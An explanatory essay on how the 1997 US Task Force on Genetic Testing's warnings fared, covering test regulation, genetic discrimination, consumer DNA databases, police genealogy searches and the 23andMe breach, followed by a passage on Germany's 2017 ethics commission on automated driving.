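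The Human Genome Project, the effort to read all human DNA, had an ethics working group in the United States. In 1994 the group reviewed a report on genetic risks by a committee of the Institute of Medicine. The committee had quoted a 1975 complaint that many screening programmes began without being evaluated first, and found it just as valid almost twenty years later. The working group then set up a Task Force on Genetic Testing, which published its final report, *Promoting Safe and Effective Genetic Testing in the United States*, in September 1997.

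Neil Holtzman of Johns Hopkins University chaired the task force. Its fifteen voting members included geneticists, counsellors, patients' representatives, and two people each from the biotechnology and insurance industries. They were asked to recommend ways to ensure that tests were safe and effective. In their introduction they treated policies against other harms, such as discrimination, as outside that task, and offered only principles on those. They also excluded gene patents. Patents let one company, Myriad Genetics, control American testing for the BRCA breast cancer genes until 2013, when the Supreme Court ruled that nobody can patent naturally occurring DNA.

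### Three questions about a test

The task force's most lasting contribution was to popularise three separate criteria for judging genetic tests, which it set out in a chapter on safety and effectiveness. *Analytical validity* is how reliably the laboratory determines whether a variant is present. *Clinical validity* is how well the result matches illness. It depends partly on clinical sensitivity, the share of people with the disease who test positive, and on positive predictive value, the share of people with a positive result who will get the disease. *Clinical utility* is whether people are better off for being tested, for instance because a treatment exists.

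Suppose 10,000 healthy people take a test for a variant that 2 per cent of them carry, and the laboratory makes no mistakes, so only the 200 carriers test positive. Suppose also that 10 per cent of carriers and 5 per cent of everyone else eventually develop the disease. Of the 200 people who test positive, 20 fall ill, so the positive predictive value is 10 per cent. Of the 9,800 who test negative, 490 fall ill. Only 20 of the 510 people who get the disease tested positive, so the clinical sensitivity is about 4 per cent.

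If a drug halved the carriers' risk, doctors would have to treat 200 people to keep 10 of them from falling ill. The test would also have given a reassuring result to 490 people who were going to fall ill. The laboratory would still pass a federal inspection, because under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA), the law that governs American medical laboratories, inspectors check analytical validity but not clinical validity or clinical utility.

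The task force reported that in families with many cases of breast cancer, 85 to 90 per cent of women with a harmful BRCA1 mutation developed the disease. It expected the risk to be lower for carriers without such a family history. In 2017 Karoline Kuchenbaecker and colleagues estimated that carriers in general had a 72 per cent risk of breast cancer by the age of 80, lower than the task force's figure for high-risk families.

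### Warnings and remedies

The task force thought that genetic testing had mostly gone well. Its first complaint was that laboratories sometimes sold tests before anyone had shown that they worked. For example, the Food and Drug Administration had approved a blood test for pregnant women to detect spinal defects in the fetus. When researchers noticed that low readings were linked to a higher chance of Down syndrome, doctors quickly began using the test for that too, without formal validation.

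Laboratory quality was also uneven, according to the report. In a survey in early 1995, about 15 per cent of laboratories that performed DNA tests for patients were not registered under CLIA, although the law required it. Eleven per cent of biotechnology companies that provided genetic tests and 16 per cent of non-profit DNA laboratories neither took part in formal proficiency testing, in which a laboratory analyses samples whose contents the organisers already know, nor exchanged samples informally. The task force also compared four brochures for breast cancer tests and found discrepancies so large that a woman might make a different decision depending on which one she read.

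These were descriptions of existing practice, but the warning about doctors was more of a forecast. Specialists had handled most predictive tests until then. The task force expected testing to grow rapidly while the number of genetic specialists stayed about the same, so doctors with little training in genetics would have to explain the results.

Its main recommendations, listed in the executive summary, were:

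- Developers should submit their evidence on validity and utility to independent reviewers before selling a test.
- Some tests should receive "stringent scrutiny", above all those that predict disease in healthy people when no second test can confirm the result.
- Officials should consider creating a genetics specialty under CLIA, with its own rules for staff and compulsory proficiency testing. Chromosome studies had a specialty, but DNA tests did not.
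- The health secretary should appoint a standing advisory committee on genetic testing, with its own staff and budget.

The task force was much less firm about enforcement. Its members rejected a national board to review research plans because it would add bureaucracy and delay. They relied instead on the local committees that already approved research on human subjects, and asked developers to comply voluntarily. They also worried that companies would stop developing tests if they had to wait years for complete evidence, and suggested that the FDA let some companies sell tests while still collecting data.

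The FDA reviewed tests that manufacturers sold as kits, but most genetic tests were services that laboratories performed with their own methods. In April 1996 the agency told the task force that it had authority over these services but was not using it. The task force listed using that authority as one of several options, which made the recommendation easy to ignore. A stronger recommendation might have prevented unanimity, because the members included industry representatives.

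### Committees that came and went

The health secretary set up the advisory committee in 1998. In 2000 its members went further than the task force and recommended that the FDA oversee all new genetic tests. The government let the committee lapse in 2002 and replaced it with the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Genetics, Health, and Society (SACGHS), which had a wider remit.

The findings of the second committee, SACGHS, sound much like the first warnings. California Healthline's *Federal Oversight Lacking for Genetic Tests, NIH Says* reports that the committee called oversight inadequate and found a growing number of tests on sale with unproven or misleading claims. The committee proposed a compulsory public register of laboratory tests. The National Institutes of Health opened a voluntary one in 2012, after the government had closed this committee too.

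Officials announced plans for a genetics specialty in 2000 but dropped them in 2006. Pew (2006), an American charitable foundation, concluded that Congress had given agencies a broad mandate to ensure accurate genetic testing, but that the agencies had not acted on it because of "inattention and delay". The task force had hoped that the federal advisory committee on laboratory rules would consider a genetics specialty, but the health department dissolved that committee in 2025, according to Epstein Becker Green's *CMS Seeks Broad Stakeholder Input on CLIA Regulations* (2026).

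### The FDA's rule and the court

In 2014 the FDA published a draft plan to regulate laboratory-developed tests, which a single laboratory designs and performs. In 2016 a committee of the House of Representatives told the agency to stop work on the plan and leave the matter to Congress, which did not pass a law. In May 2024 the FDA issued a rule that classed such tests as medical devices. *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, by Papagiannopoulos, describes the rule and its defeat. The FDA planned to phase in the requirements over four years, ending with review before sale for many new tests. It estimated that 1,181 laboratories offered about 79,000 tests of all kinds, and that the rule would cost between US$12.6 billion and US$79 billion over twenty years.

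Laboratories sued, and on 31 March 2025 a federal judge in Texas, Sean Jordan, struck the rule down. He held that a device in law is a physical object, whereas a laboratory test is a professional service. He reasoned that a radiologist who reads an X-ray uses a device, but the reading is not a device. He also thought that Congress would have had little reason to pass CLIA in 1988 if the FDA could already regulate laboratory tests. The FDA had argued that the two laws complement each other, because CLIA covers how well a laboratory performs a test and device law covers whether the test is well designed.

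The government did not appeal, and the FDA withdrew the rule in September 2025. If the judge was right, the FDA never had the authority it described to the task force in 1996. No federal agency now checks the clinical validity of most laboratory-developed tests, although New York State reviews those offered to its residents.

In July 2026 the agencies that run CLIA asked for comments on modernising its rules, whose technical standards mostly date from 1992. They asked, among other things, whether laboratories should have to establish clinical validity. Discoveries in Health Policy's *CMS RFI* (2026) reports that they also mentioned molecular testing as a possible new specialty, 29 years after the task force suggested one. The request does not commit the agencies to any changes. In *Urgent action needed for safe laboratory testing*, the pathologist Sundling (2026) wrote that a professional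 society expected a proposal for deregulation to come next.

A bill introduced in May 2026, the *Enhancing Clinical Laboratory Innovation and Access Act of 2026*, would come closer to what the task force wanted. It would keep laboratory-developed tests outside FDA oversight but require a reasonable assurance of their analytical and clinical validity. A laboratory could support its claim with evidence ranging from a clinical study to case histories, and outside review would be optional. The bill would not require clinical utility, and it will lapse when Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it.

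Many laboratory professionals think the existing system works. The Association for Molecular Pathology (2026) points to proficiency surveys in which laboratory-developed tests have performed excellently for a decade or more. That is good evidence that the laboratory problems the task force feared have diminished, at least among laboratories that take part. But proficiency surveys mainly test whether laboratories find the right variant, and a laboratory could do that perfectly while selling a test that predicts almost nothing, as in the invented example.

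### Unproven and misread tests

Prenatal screening shows how that can happen. Since the 2010s laboratories have offered blood tests in pregnancy that look for missing pieces of fetal chromosomes. In January 2022 the *New York Times* found that positive results for several very rare conditions were wrong about 85 per cent of the time. As with the false matches in the 1970s driver register, the main reason was rarity, since hardly any of the fetuses tested had the conditions. That April the FDA warned that some women had ended pregnancies based on screening results alone.

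Genetic tests that claimed to predict which antidepressant or other drug would suit a patient caused a similar problem. In 2018 the FDA warned that many of these claims lacked evidence and that some doctors might have changed patients' medication because of them.

Other errors arise when a laboratory reads the DNA correctly but misjudges what a variant means. In 2016, Michael Ackerman and colleagues described a family in which a boy had died suddenly. Doctors found a rare variant in a heart gene in his surviving brother, diagnosed an inherited heart rhythm disorder and implanted a defibrillator. Other relatives received the same diagnosis. Ackerman's team later showed that the variant was harmless and that the dead boy had not carried it. The task force's first criterion, independent replication of the link between a variant and a disease, would have kept such a variant out of a diagnosis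 if anyone had enforced it.

Laboratories now label many findings as "variants of uncertain significance", meaning that nobody yet knows whether they are harmful. Doctors are not supposed to act on them. When Allison Kurian and colleagues surveyed American breast surgeons, half of those who treated few breast cancer patients said they managed women with an uncertain BRCA variant just as they would women with a harmful mutation. About a quarter of surgeons with many such patients said the same. This bears out the task force's forecast about untrained doctors. But its foresight was incomplete, because its discussion of clinical validity dealt with mutations that a test misses and not with variants that a test finds but nobody can interpret.

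The task force was clearer about ancestry. In its chapter on safety, it warned that variants differ in frequency between ethnic groups, and recommended that developers validate each test on people like those who would use it. Researchers nevertheless went on studying mostly people of European descent. In 2016 Arjun Manrai and colleagues examined tests for an inherited thickening of the heart muscle that can cause sudden death. Laboratories had told several patients, all of African or unspecified ancestry, that they carried harmful variants, and later reclassified those variants as benign. The most common of these variants were significantly more frequent among Black Americans than among white Americans. Simulations suggested that including even a few Black Americans among the healthy people used for comparison would probably have prevented the mistakes.

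The task force named both these harms and the safeguards against them, but its warnings went unheeded. No one knows how often such harms occur. The task force wanted developers to keep collecting data after a test went on sale. Without such a system, most errors come to light only when a specialist or journalist happens to look again.

### Would bad news harm people?

The task force also worried about the psychological effects of test results. People who had not inherited a family disease might feel guilty towards relatives who had, and those with negative results might wrongly think they were safe. It asked for studies to make sure that testing did not cause psychological harm, especially when no treatment existed.

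The best known of these are the REVEAL trials, which the genome project's ethics programme helped to fund. They concern APOE, a gene the task force had also discussed. A common form of the gene, called e4, raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease but does not make it certain. In the first trial, which Robert Green and colleagues reported in 2009, 162 healthy adults with a parent who had the disease received counselling and an estimate of their risk. The researchers told a randomly chosen group their APOE result, withheld it from the rest, and measured everyone's mood over the following year.

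The two groups had nearly the same average scores for anxiety (4.5 for people who learned their result and 4.4 for those who did not) and depression (8.8 and 8.7). Even people who learned that they had e4 were no more anxious or depressed than those who were not told their result, although they were more distressed about the test itself than people who learned that they did not have e4.

The volunteers had chosen to take part, and the researchers had excluded people with severe anxiety or depression. Counselling might also have reduced the volunteers' distress. A later REVEAL trial with 343 people therefore compared the full counselling with a shorter version, and average distress stayed low in every group. Cinnamon Bloss and colleagues followed 2,037 people who had bought a commercial genetic risk profile, and in 2011 reported no measurable rise in anxiety. But more than 1,500 others dropped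 out of that study and may have reacted differently.

Huntington's disease is a harder case, because the test predicts the disease with near certainty and nothing stops it. In 1999 Elisabeth Almqvist and colleagues collected reports on 4,527 people who had taken the test in various countries. Forty-four of them, just under 1 per cent, had killed themselves, attempted suicide or entered a psychiatric hospital. All five who died by suicide already had signs of the disease, which makes it difficult to blame the test result alone. Most of the people tested had gone through careful counselling, so the figure may be low partly because counselling prevented harm.

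Later reviews agree that serious distress is rare, but a test result can have effects that mood questionnaires miss. In 2014 Tara Lineweaver and colleagues compared older adults who knew their APOE result with others who did not. Among people with the e4 variant, those who knew they had it rated their memory as worse and did worse on a memory test. In an experiment published in 2019, Bradley Turnwald and colleagues gave people randomly assigned results for a gene linked to exercise. Those told they had the unfavourable version performed worse on a treadmill, whichever version they really had. Fears of widespread despair seem to have been unfounded for most tests, but the task force did not mention the smaller harm of self-fulfilling expectations.

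Gareth Hollands and colleagues combined 18 studies in 2016 and found that learning one's genetic risk did not lead people to stop smoking, eat better or exercise more, as many had hoped it would. They also found little sign of depression or anxiety, which suggests that most people react less to genetic information than experts expected.

### Discrimination

The task force held that nobody should face unfair discrimination because of a genetic test, whether from insurers, employers or schools. A case involving an employer came in 2001, when the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission accused a railway company, Burlington Northern Santa Fe, of secretly testing workers with wrist injuries for a genetic predisposition. The company settled in 2002 for up to US$2.2 million.

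Congress passed the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act in 2008, thirteen years after the first such bill. The Act bars health insurers from using genetic information, including family medical history, to refuse coverage or set premiums, and bars employers from using it in decisions about staff. It does not apply to life, disability or long-term care insurance, to employers with fewer than fifteen workers, or to illnesses that have already appeared.

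The EEOC received 201 complaints under the Act in 2010 and has received about 200 to 450 in most years since, well under 1 per cent of all its complaints. Many concern employers who asked about family history in medical examinations. The agency's first lawsuit under the Act was over such questions, and the fabric distributor it sued settled for US$50,000 in 2013. In the most famous case, a warehouse company in Georgia tested two workers' DNA to find out who was leaving faeces on the premises. Neither was responsible, and a jury awarded them more than US$2 million in 2015. Hardly anyone has shown that an employer used a predictive test to avoid hiring someone likely to fall ill.

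Such low numbers could mean that the law works or that employers and insurers never had much interest in genetic tests. Some evidence on health insurance comes from before 2008, when many states already had their own laws. In 2000, Mark Hall and Stephen Rich compared states with and without these laws and found almost no well-documented cases of health insurers using predictive results in either group. This suggests a false alarm, but few people had taken such tests by then, and insurers knew that Congress was watching. The question has mattered less since 2014, because the Affordable Care Act stops American health insurers from charging people more for being ill or at risk of illness.

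Life insurers, by contrast, have a strong reason to care about diseases of middle age, because their policies can last thirty years. In 2013 Yann Joly and colleagues reviewed 33 studies of genetic discrimination in life insurance and found individual cases, but no conclusive proof of a systematic problem except in Huntington's disease. In a Canadian survey by Yvonne Bombard and colleagues, 40 per cent of 233 healthy people at risk of Huntington's reported discrimination, most often by insurers. They usually attributed it to their family history rather than a test, so rules that cover only test results would not have helped many of them.

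Australian life insurers could ask for genetic results until July 2019, when the industry adopted a moratorium for policies below certain limits, such as A$500,000 of death cover. Jane Tiller and colleagues evaluated it for the government and concluded in 2023 that self-regulation did not protect people adequately. In September 2024 the government promised a legal ban, and it introduced a bill the following year. Canada made it a crime in 2017 to demand a genetic test as a condition of a contract. Under a British agreement, insurers may consider only one predictive result, for Huntington's disease, and only for life insurance above £500,000. In the United States, Florida has banned the use of genetic results in life, disability and long-term care insurance since 2020, but most states have not.

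Insurers reply that people who know they are at high risk will buy more cover, which raises the price for everyone else. The first REVEAL trial partly supports this. Cathleen Zick and colleagues found that 17 per cent of participants who learned they had e4 changed their long-term care insurance within a year, compared with 2 per cent of those who learned they did not. The trial was small, however. Few people take such tests, so the effect on prices has probably been slight so far.

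For health insurance and jobs, the evidence leans towards a false alarm, though there were a few real cases and it is unclear how many more the law prevented. For life insurance, the warning proved right wherever insurers could still use the results. Fear of discrimination also put some people off taking part in research. In 2015 Green and colleagues reported that about a quarter of people who declined to join a genome sequencing study gave discrimination as a reason. The 2008 Act was meant to reassure such people, but when Amanda Lenartz and colleagues surveyed Americans more than a decade later, most knew little or nothing about it.

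## DNA databases, police searches and consumer tests

The task force on genetic testing confined itself to clinical advice, partly by defining a genetic test as one with a clinical purpose, such as predicting or diagnosing a disease. The definition excluded forensic testing, according to the online summary from NHGRI, the US government's genome research institute. It also excluded tests for ancestry or kinship. DNA databases for police and genealogists were therefore a *scope exclusion*. That was defensible in 1997, because expert committees of the National Research Council had already advised on forensic DNA, and hardly anyone outside a laboratory collected DNA for family history.

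The task force came closer to predicting later developments in a short passage on marketing. Many laboratories advertised to the public, and a few accepted samples from people whose own doctor was not involved. The task force noted that lay people could collect their own samples, since DNA can come from saliva or cheek cells. It wanted them to talk first to a health professional who understood genetics, and it discouraged companies from marketing predictive tests to the public, but it proposed no way to enforce this.

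The standing committee that followed the task force took a wider view of genetic testing. The Gray Sheet's *"Genetic Testing" Detailed Definition Adopted By HHS Advisory Committee* (2000) reports that the committee's new definition included uses outside the clinic. The government let the committee lapse two years later.

### Saliva by post

FamilyTreeDNA began selling DNA tests to American genealogists in 2000, and 23andMe followed in 2007 with a saliva test that also estimated disease risks. In 2009, 23andMe added a service that compares customers' DNA and connects relatives. *Family secrets* (Guerrini, Robinson and colleagues, 2022) reports that the main databases held about 5.5 million profiles in early 2017 and an estimated 38 million in 2021, though many people have profiles in more than one.

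In November 2013 the FDA ordered 23andMe to stop selling its health reports because the company had not shown that they were accurate. The agency later allowed some, including a report on Alzheimer's risk in 2017 and one on three BRCA variants in 2018. Those three variants occur mainly in people of Ashkenazi Jewish descent, and more than a thousand other BRCA variants are harmful. A customer of different ancestry whose report finds none of the three has learned almost nothing about her risk, and may not have a doctor to explain this.

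Customers can also download their raw data and have other websites interpret it. In 2018 Stephany Tandy-Connor and colleagues checked the variants that 49 patients had found in this way, and 40 per cent were not in the patients' DNA. The advice on marketing was an *unheeded warning*, but the harm seems to have been modest. *Disputing your roots*, a computational analysis of how customers react to ancestry tests, cites a large study in which 46 per cent of customers were surprised by their results and fewer than 1 per cent were severely distressed.

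### How a cousin's DNA identifies a stranger

Parents pass on DNA in long stretches, which get shorter and fewer with each generation. If two people have a long identical stretch, they almost certainly inherited it from the same ancestor. On average, first cousins share an eighth of their DNA, second cousins a thirty-second, and third cousins, who share a pair of great-great-grandparents, less than 1 per cent. Consumer tests read several hundred thousand points on the genome, which is enough to detect such small amounts. The FBI's national database stores only about twenty markers per person, which is enough to identify that person or a very close relative but not a distant cousin.

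Police who want to identify an unknown person from a crime-scene sample therefore proceed as follows:

1. A laboratory reads the sample at the same points as a consumer test, and investigators upload the file to a genealogy database.
2. The database lists users who share segments with the unknown person. The total length of the segments suggests how closely they are related.
3. Genealogists trace the matches' family trees back through public records until they find ancestors that several matches have in common, then trace all the descendants of those ancestors forward to the present.
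4. They rule out descendants of the wrong sex or age, and those who lived too far away.
5. Police obtain DNA from whoever remains, often from rubbish, and compare it directly with the sample.

Only the last step is proof. The others produce a lead.

The method became famous in April 2018, when police arrested Joseph DeAngelo, a 72-year-old former policeman, as the Golden State Killer. The killer had committed at least 13 murders and about 50 rapes in California in the 1970s and 1980s. Investigators had uploaded a DNA profile from an old rape kit to GEDmatch, a free website where people post results from other testing companies. The site found 10 to 20 distant relatives who shared a set of great-great-great-grandparents with the killer. Months of work on family trees left two suspects, and a relative's DNA test cleared one. Police then matched the killer's DNA to samples from DeAngelo's car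 door handle and a tissue in his rubbish. He pleaded guilty in 2020 and received a life sentence.

In December 2020 the *Los Angeles Times* reported that the investigators had also searched FamilyTreeDNA and MyHeritage without the customers' knowledge, and that MyHeritage had supplied the closest match.

### How many people can be found

In October 2018 Yaniv Erlich and colleagues used the data of 1.28 million MyHeritage customers, most of them of northern European descent, to estimate how often the method would find a relative. They left out matches between close relatives, who often buy tests together, and found that about 60 per cent of searches for an American of European descent would find a third cousin or someone closer. They predicted that a database covering 2 per cent of a population would provide such a match for nearly everyone in that population. For white Americans, 2 per cent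 is about three million people.

A search can often find a relative even when the database covers a small share of the population, because each person has many detectable relatives. Suppose someone has 150 living relatives close enough to detect, each with the same independent chance of being in the database. If the database covers 0.5 per cent of the population, the chance that it contains none of them is 0.995 to the power of 150, or 47 per cent, so a search finds at least one 53 per cent of the time. At 2 per cent coverage, it finds at least one 95 per cent of the time.

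Erlich's team also assumed in its forecast that users are a random sample of the population, although some families and ethnic groups test far more than others. Customers of mainly African descent were less likely to have a match. A match alone also doesn't identify a person, since the team calculated that a typical third-cousin match leaves about 850 candidates. Knowing where the person lived to within 100 miles removes 57 per cent of them, knowing the age to within five years removes 91 per cent of the rest, and knowing the sex halves the remainder, leaving 16 or 17 people to investigate.

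The databases have since grown well past the predicted threshold, but the largest companies do not let police search them without a court order. The number of Americans police can identify this way now depends more on company rules than on genetics.

### Crimes solved and searches disputed

The Canadian legal scholar Tracey Dowdeswell had counted more than 500 cases solved with this method by the end of 2022, including many in which it identified human remains. The method also cleared Christopher Tapp, who spent twenty years in prison for the 1996 murder of Angie Dodge in Idaho and was released in 2017 under a deal with prosecutors. In 2019 genealogists traced the DNA from the scene to another man, who confessed, and a court exonerated Tapp.

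The same murder investigation also shows the danger. In 2014 police searched an older genealogical database and found a partial match to a man who had donated his DNA to a family history project. They suspected his son, the film-maker Michael Usry, and obtained a warrant for his DNA, which cleared him after about a month. A cruder type of test caused that mistake, but even the newer method requires police to look into the families of innocent people.

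In a 2018 survey of 1,587 people by Christi Guerrini and others, 79 per cent supported police searches of genealogy sites, and 65 per cent accepted that police might create fake profiles to do it. GEDmatch's operators had promised to limit searches to murders and sexual assaults, but they made an exception for an assault in Utah. After users complained in May 2019, the site excluded everyone from police searches unless they opted in. The US Justice Department issued a policy the same year that restricts its agents to serious crimes and to databases that warn users that police may search them. Maryland has required a judge's approval for such searches since 2021.

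Opting in solves only part of the problem, because a person who agrees to a search also exposes cousins who were never asked. Supporters of the method reply that nobody has a right to stop a relative from helping to catch a murderer. This argument is persuasive for murder but less so for minor offences, so the limits on the type of crime are important.

### The 23andMe breach

Between April and September 2023, an attacker tried usernames and passwords stolen from other websites on 23andMe's login page. This technique, called credential stuffing, works on people who reuse passwords. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) reports that the attacker entered around 14,601 accounts, or about one customer in a thousand.

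The attacker used those accounts to copy information about 6.9 million people, nearly half of all customers. Hemenway (2026) reports in *Claimants of 23andMe Data Breach to Get $46.75M in Settlement Deal* that 5.5 million of the profiles came from DNA Relatives, the matching service, and 1.4 million from a family tree feature. Anyone logged in to the service could see their matches' profiles, so each stolen password exposed more than 470 people on average. A customer's data could be stolen because of a distant cousin's bad password, even if her own was excellent. The attacker offered some of the data for sale, including lists of customers with Ashkenazi Jewish or Chinese ancestry.

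23andMe at one point blamed its users for the data theft. But according to an Iowa attorney general's announcement, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Announces Multistate Settlement of Bankruptcy Claims Against 23andMe* (River Cities' Reader, 2026), investigators found that the company had not required a second proof of identity at login, checked passwords against lists of stolen ones, or properly investigated a massive spike in login attempts. It learned of the theft months after the data became public.

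Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, fined 23andMe £2.31 million in June 2025, or about £15 for each of the 155,592 UK residents affected (*23andMe fined £2.31 million for failing to protect UK users' genetic data*, 2025). The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, which investigated jointly with the ICO, counted nearly 320,000 affected Canadians but has no power to impose fines.

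American states had to seek payment alongside other creditors because 23andMe had filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. In July 2026, 42 attorneys general settled for US$18 million, although the court had allowed claims of US$150 million. Customers who joined the class action will share US$46.75 million, in payments from US$50 to US$10,000. California sued separately, but a bankruptcy judge ruled in July that it could not seek damages (Stempel, *California cannot seek damages from 23andMe successor over 2023 data breach*, 2026). In October the state settled for US$6 million, subject to the court's approval (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Secures $6 Million Settlement in 23andMe Litigation*, 2026).

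### Selling the database

23andMe's most valuable asset was its customers' DNA data. In July 2025 TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit organisation controlled by 23andMe's co-founder and former chief executive Anne Wojcicki, bought the company's assets for US$305 million. The sale included saliva samples as well as data (Smalley, 2026, *23andMe successor settles with California for $6 million over cybersecurity failings*). California had tried to block the sale, arguing that state law required each customer's consent.

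The terms are stricter than the law required. TTAM must follow comprehensive privacy laws without claiming exceptions, improve security and keep letting customers delete their data. About 1.9 million people had asked for deletion by June 2025, 23andMe's interim chief executive told Congress. So far nobody has reported that an insurer or data broker obtained customers' genomes, as many customers had feared. But the conditions came from bargaining in a bankruptcy court, and a different buyer or less attentive attorneys general might have produced weaker ones.

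### Unexpected parents

Guerrini's team ran the largest survey of what people learn from relative matching. In October 2020 FamilyTreeDNA emailed about a million people, and 23,196 sent usable replies within eight days. Of respondents, 82 per cent had identified at least one genetic relative and 61 per cent had learned something new about themselves or their family. A total of 1,171 respondents (5 per cent) discovered a sibling they had not known about, and another 646 (3 per cent) learned that a parent was not their biological parent. Nearly half of the 131 donor-conceived respondents had learned how they were conceived through a matching service.

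Most people who made a discovery of any kind were glad of it or unaffected. Only 2 per cent reported mainly negative consequences, and average regret over joining was 10 on a scale from 0 to 100. The results were worse for the 646 who learned that someone they had believed to be their biological parent was not. Of these, 17 per cent reported negative consequences and 14 per cent no longer felt like themselves. Even so, 52 per cent of this group called the consequences positive, and 45 per cent said their feelings about themselves finally made sense. One respondent wrote that "Truth is not always better," and another described a nervous breakdown.

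If 3 per cent of the 38 million profiles led to such a discovery, about a million people would have made one. That estimate is probably too high, since many people have several profiles and the respondents were enthusiasts with an average age of 63, most of whom had tested with more than one company. The effect of the low response rate, about 2 per cent, is harder to guess, because people whose families had broken up might have ignored the email or been especially keen to reply. The survey also left out mothers, donors and half-siblings who had never joined a database but whose secrets came out anyway.

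The satisfaction figures need some caution too. *Adoptees' views and experiences of direct-to-consumer (DTC) genomic testing*, an interview study in Britain, found that adoptees insisted they had no regrets while describing disappointment and sadness. For some families, however, the tests have a medical benefit. In a project that helps people warn distant relatives about inherited cancer, 38 of 57 families mentioned using consumer DNA tests to find those relatives, according to *Extended Family Outreach in Hereditary Cancer*.

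### If the principles had been binding

The 1997 report contained principles on consent, confidentiality and relatives. If Congress had imposed them on companies and kept the task force's definition of a genetic test, they would have applied to 23andMe's health reports but not to ancestry tests or matching, because the definition was limited to clinical purposes.

The consent principle would have changed little for customers who read what they signed, because the major companies already ask permission before matching anyone. The task force also wanted a health professional to explain the possible consequences before the test. This explanation might have prepared some of the 46 per cent of survey respondents who joined only for general reasons such as curiosity or building a family tree. It could not have helped DeAngelo's cousins, who did not know that a murderer was in the family, or a mother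 whose child took the test.

The confidentiality principle was much stricter. NHGRI's full text of the report rules out giving identifiable results to any outside party, including government agencies, without the customer's written consent. The secret search of MyHeritage would have broken this rule. It is less clear how the rule would apply to GEDmatch, since its users had posted their own data on an open website, but GEDmatch's later opt-in system is close to what the task force wanted. The rule would have had its greatest effect on the bankruptcy, because a buyer is an outside party. TTAM would have needed written consent from millions of customers and would probably have ended up with a much smaller database.

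The task force said too little about theft for the 23andMe breach to count as a *hit*. It asked laboratories to transmit results in ways that kept them from unauthorised people, but the outsiders it named were insurers, employers and government agencies. Besides, 23andMe already had legal duties to protect its data and failed to meet them.

The principle on relatives fits consumer testing worst. It forbade health care providers to inform a patient's family without permission, except to prevent serious harm. The Institute of Medicine committee whose 1994 report led to the task force advised doctors who discovered false paternity to tell the mother but not to volunteer it to her partner. Both rules assume that a professional sees the result first and decides who should know. A matching service shows it to two consenting customers at once, and the person it could harm most may be someone else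 who has never heard of the company. The task force noted that harm can result when relatives pass genetic information to each other, and it asked for strategies to help them do it well but suggested none.

More than ten US states have passed genetic privacy laws for consumer testing companies since 2021. They mostly follow the 1997 model, in which the person who gave the sample decides who may see the result, so relatives have no say.

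## 2017: Germany's commission on automated driving and unavoidable accidents

In 2016 Germany's transport minister, Alexander Dobrindt, appointed a commission to write ethical guidelines for automated driving. Carmakers already sold cars that steered and braked under a driver's supervision, but nobody could buy one that drove itself, so most of what the commission discussed had not happened yet.

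The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving first met on 30 September 2016. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired it. The fourteen members included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a Catholic bishop, the president of the main motoring club, the head of the consumers' federation, and senior executives of Daimler and Volkswagen. Nobody represented pedestrians or cyclists. The members formed five working groups, held five plenary meetings and went on test drives. They also heard outside experts, and the expert on how drivers and machines interact worked for the car industry's association.

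The commission's report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), published by the ministry (then abbreviated BMVI), contains twenty rules. Dobrindt and Di Fabio presented it on 20 June 2017, according to *BMVI Ethics Commission publishes automated driving guidelines* (2017), an announcement by acatech, the German academy of engineering. A law that let drivers hand over control to a sufficiently automated car took effect the next day, so the report came too late to shape it. Traffic Technology Today reported that the cabinet adopted an action plan to carry out the commission's results.

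### Levels of automation

Engineers grade automated driving by how much the car does and what it still needs from a human:

- At Level 0 the driver does everything, and at Level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed.
- At Level 2 the car controls both, but the driver must watch the road constantly.
- At Level 3 the car drives itself in some conditions. The driver may do other things but must take over when the car asks.
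- At Level 4 the car needs no driver in defined conditions, such as certain roads, speeds and weather.
- At Level 5 it needs no driver anywhere.

According to the research service of the Bundestag, the German parliament, Level 3 automation was unlawful or at least problematic in Germany before the legal changes of 2016 and 2017. A later government report to the Bundestag noted that nobody had yet applied to license a car with Level 3 or Level 4 functions.

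The commissioners wrote that they focused on Levels 4 and 5. They gave a few paragraphs to Level 2, the only one of the higher levels then on sale. In those, they worried that assistance systems might begin giving drivers orders, for example by preventing a driver who had skipped a rest break from starting the car. They did not discuss drivers who trust such a system too much.

### The twenty rules

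The first group of rules concerns safety. Authorities should license an automated system only if it is expected to cause less harm than human drivers. If it is, the remaining accidents are no reason to ban it, and introducing it may even be a moral duty. But the commissioners opposed forcing people to use such cars merely because they are safer, since they thought people should be free to turn down a useful technology.

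The commission expected liability to move from motorists to manufacturers, operators and the public bodies that make decisions about roads and rules. It said manufacturers should keep monitoring the cars they had sold and improve them where possible. It wanted owners and users to decide who receives the data a car collects. It feared that a central traffic control system could track everyone on the road, and it wanted early action to keep carmakers from gaining the hold over data that search engines and social networks already had.

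Several rules deal with *handover*, the passing of control from the car to the driver. It must always be clear whether the car or the driver is in charge, and the car should record this. Designers should make sudden handovers virtually unnecessary, and in an emergency the car must reach a safe condition without human help. Driving schools should teach people to use the systems properly. The commissioners wanted software that continues learning after the car is sold to be kept away from safety-critical functions until its safety was sufficiently certain.

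### When somebody must be hurt

Rules 7 to 9 received the most public attention. They cover accidents a car cannot avoid, where its software can affect only who or what it hits.

Rule 7 puts human life before animals and property. The commissioners saw that this could go wrong, since a car that hits a road tanker to spare a pedestrian might cause an oil spill that injures many people. They adopted the rule anyway because it would work in most cases and engineers could implement it.

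Under Rule 8, programmers cannot write a program that settles a true choice between one life and another in a way that is beyond ethical question. A human driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully in Germany, but a court may find that he was not to blame. Judges decide whether he was to blame afterwards, knowing the circumstances, whereas a programmer would have to decide in advance for every case.

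Rule 9 forbids choosing victims by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. It also forbids offsetting one victim against another, and it bars those who create traffic risks from sacrificing uninvolved people. But under the rule, general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".

These rules owe much to a ruling on hijacked aircraft. After the attacks of September 2001, Germany passed a law that let the armed forces shoot down a plane that hijackers meant to use as a weapon. The Federal Constitutional Court struck it down in 2006. The court's summary of the judgment, *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006), explains that a state treats innocent passengers as "mere objects" if it kills them to save others. The judges thought it made no difference that the passengers would probably die anyway.

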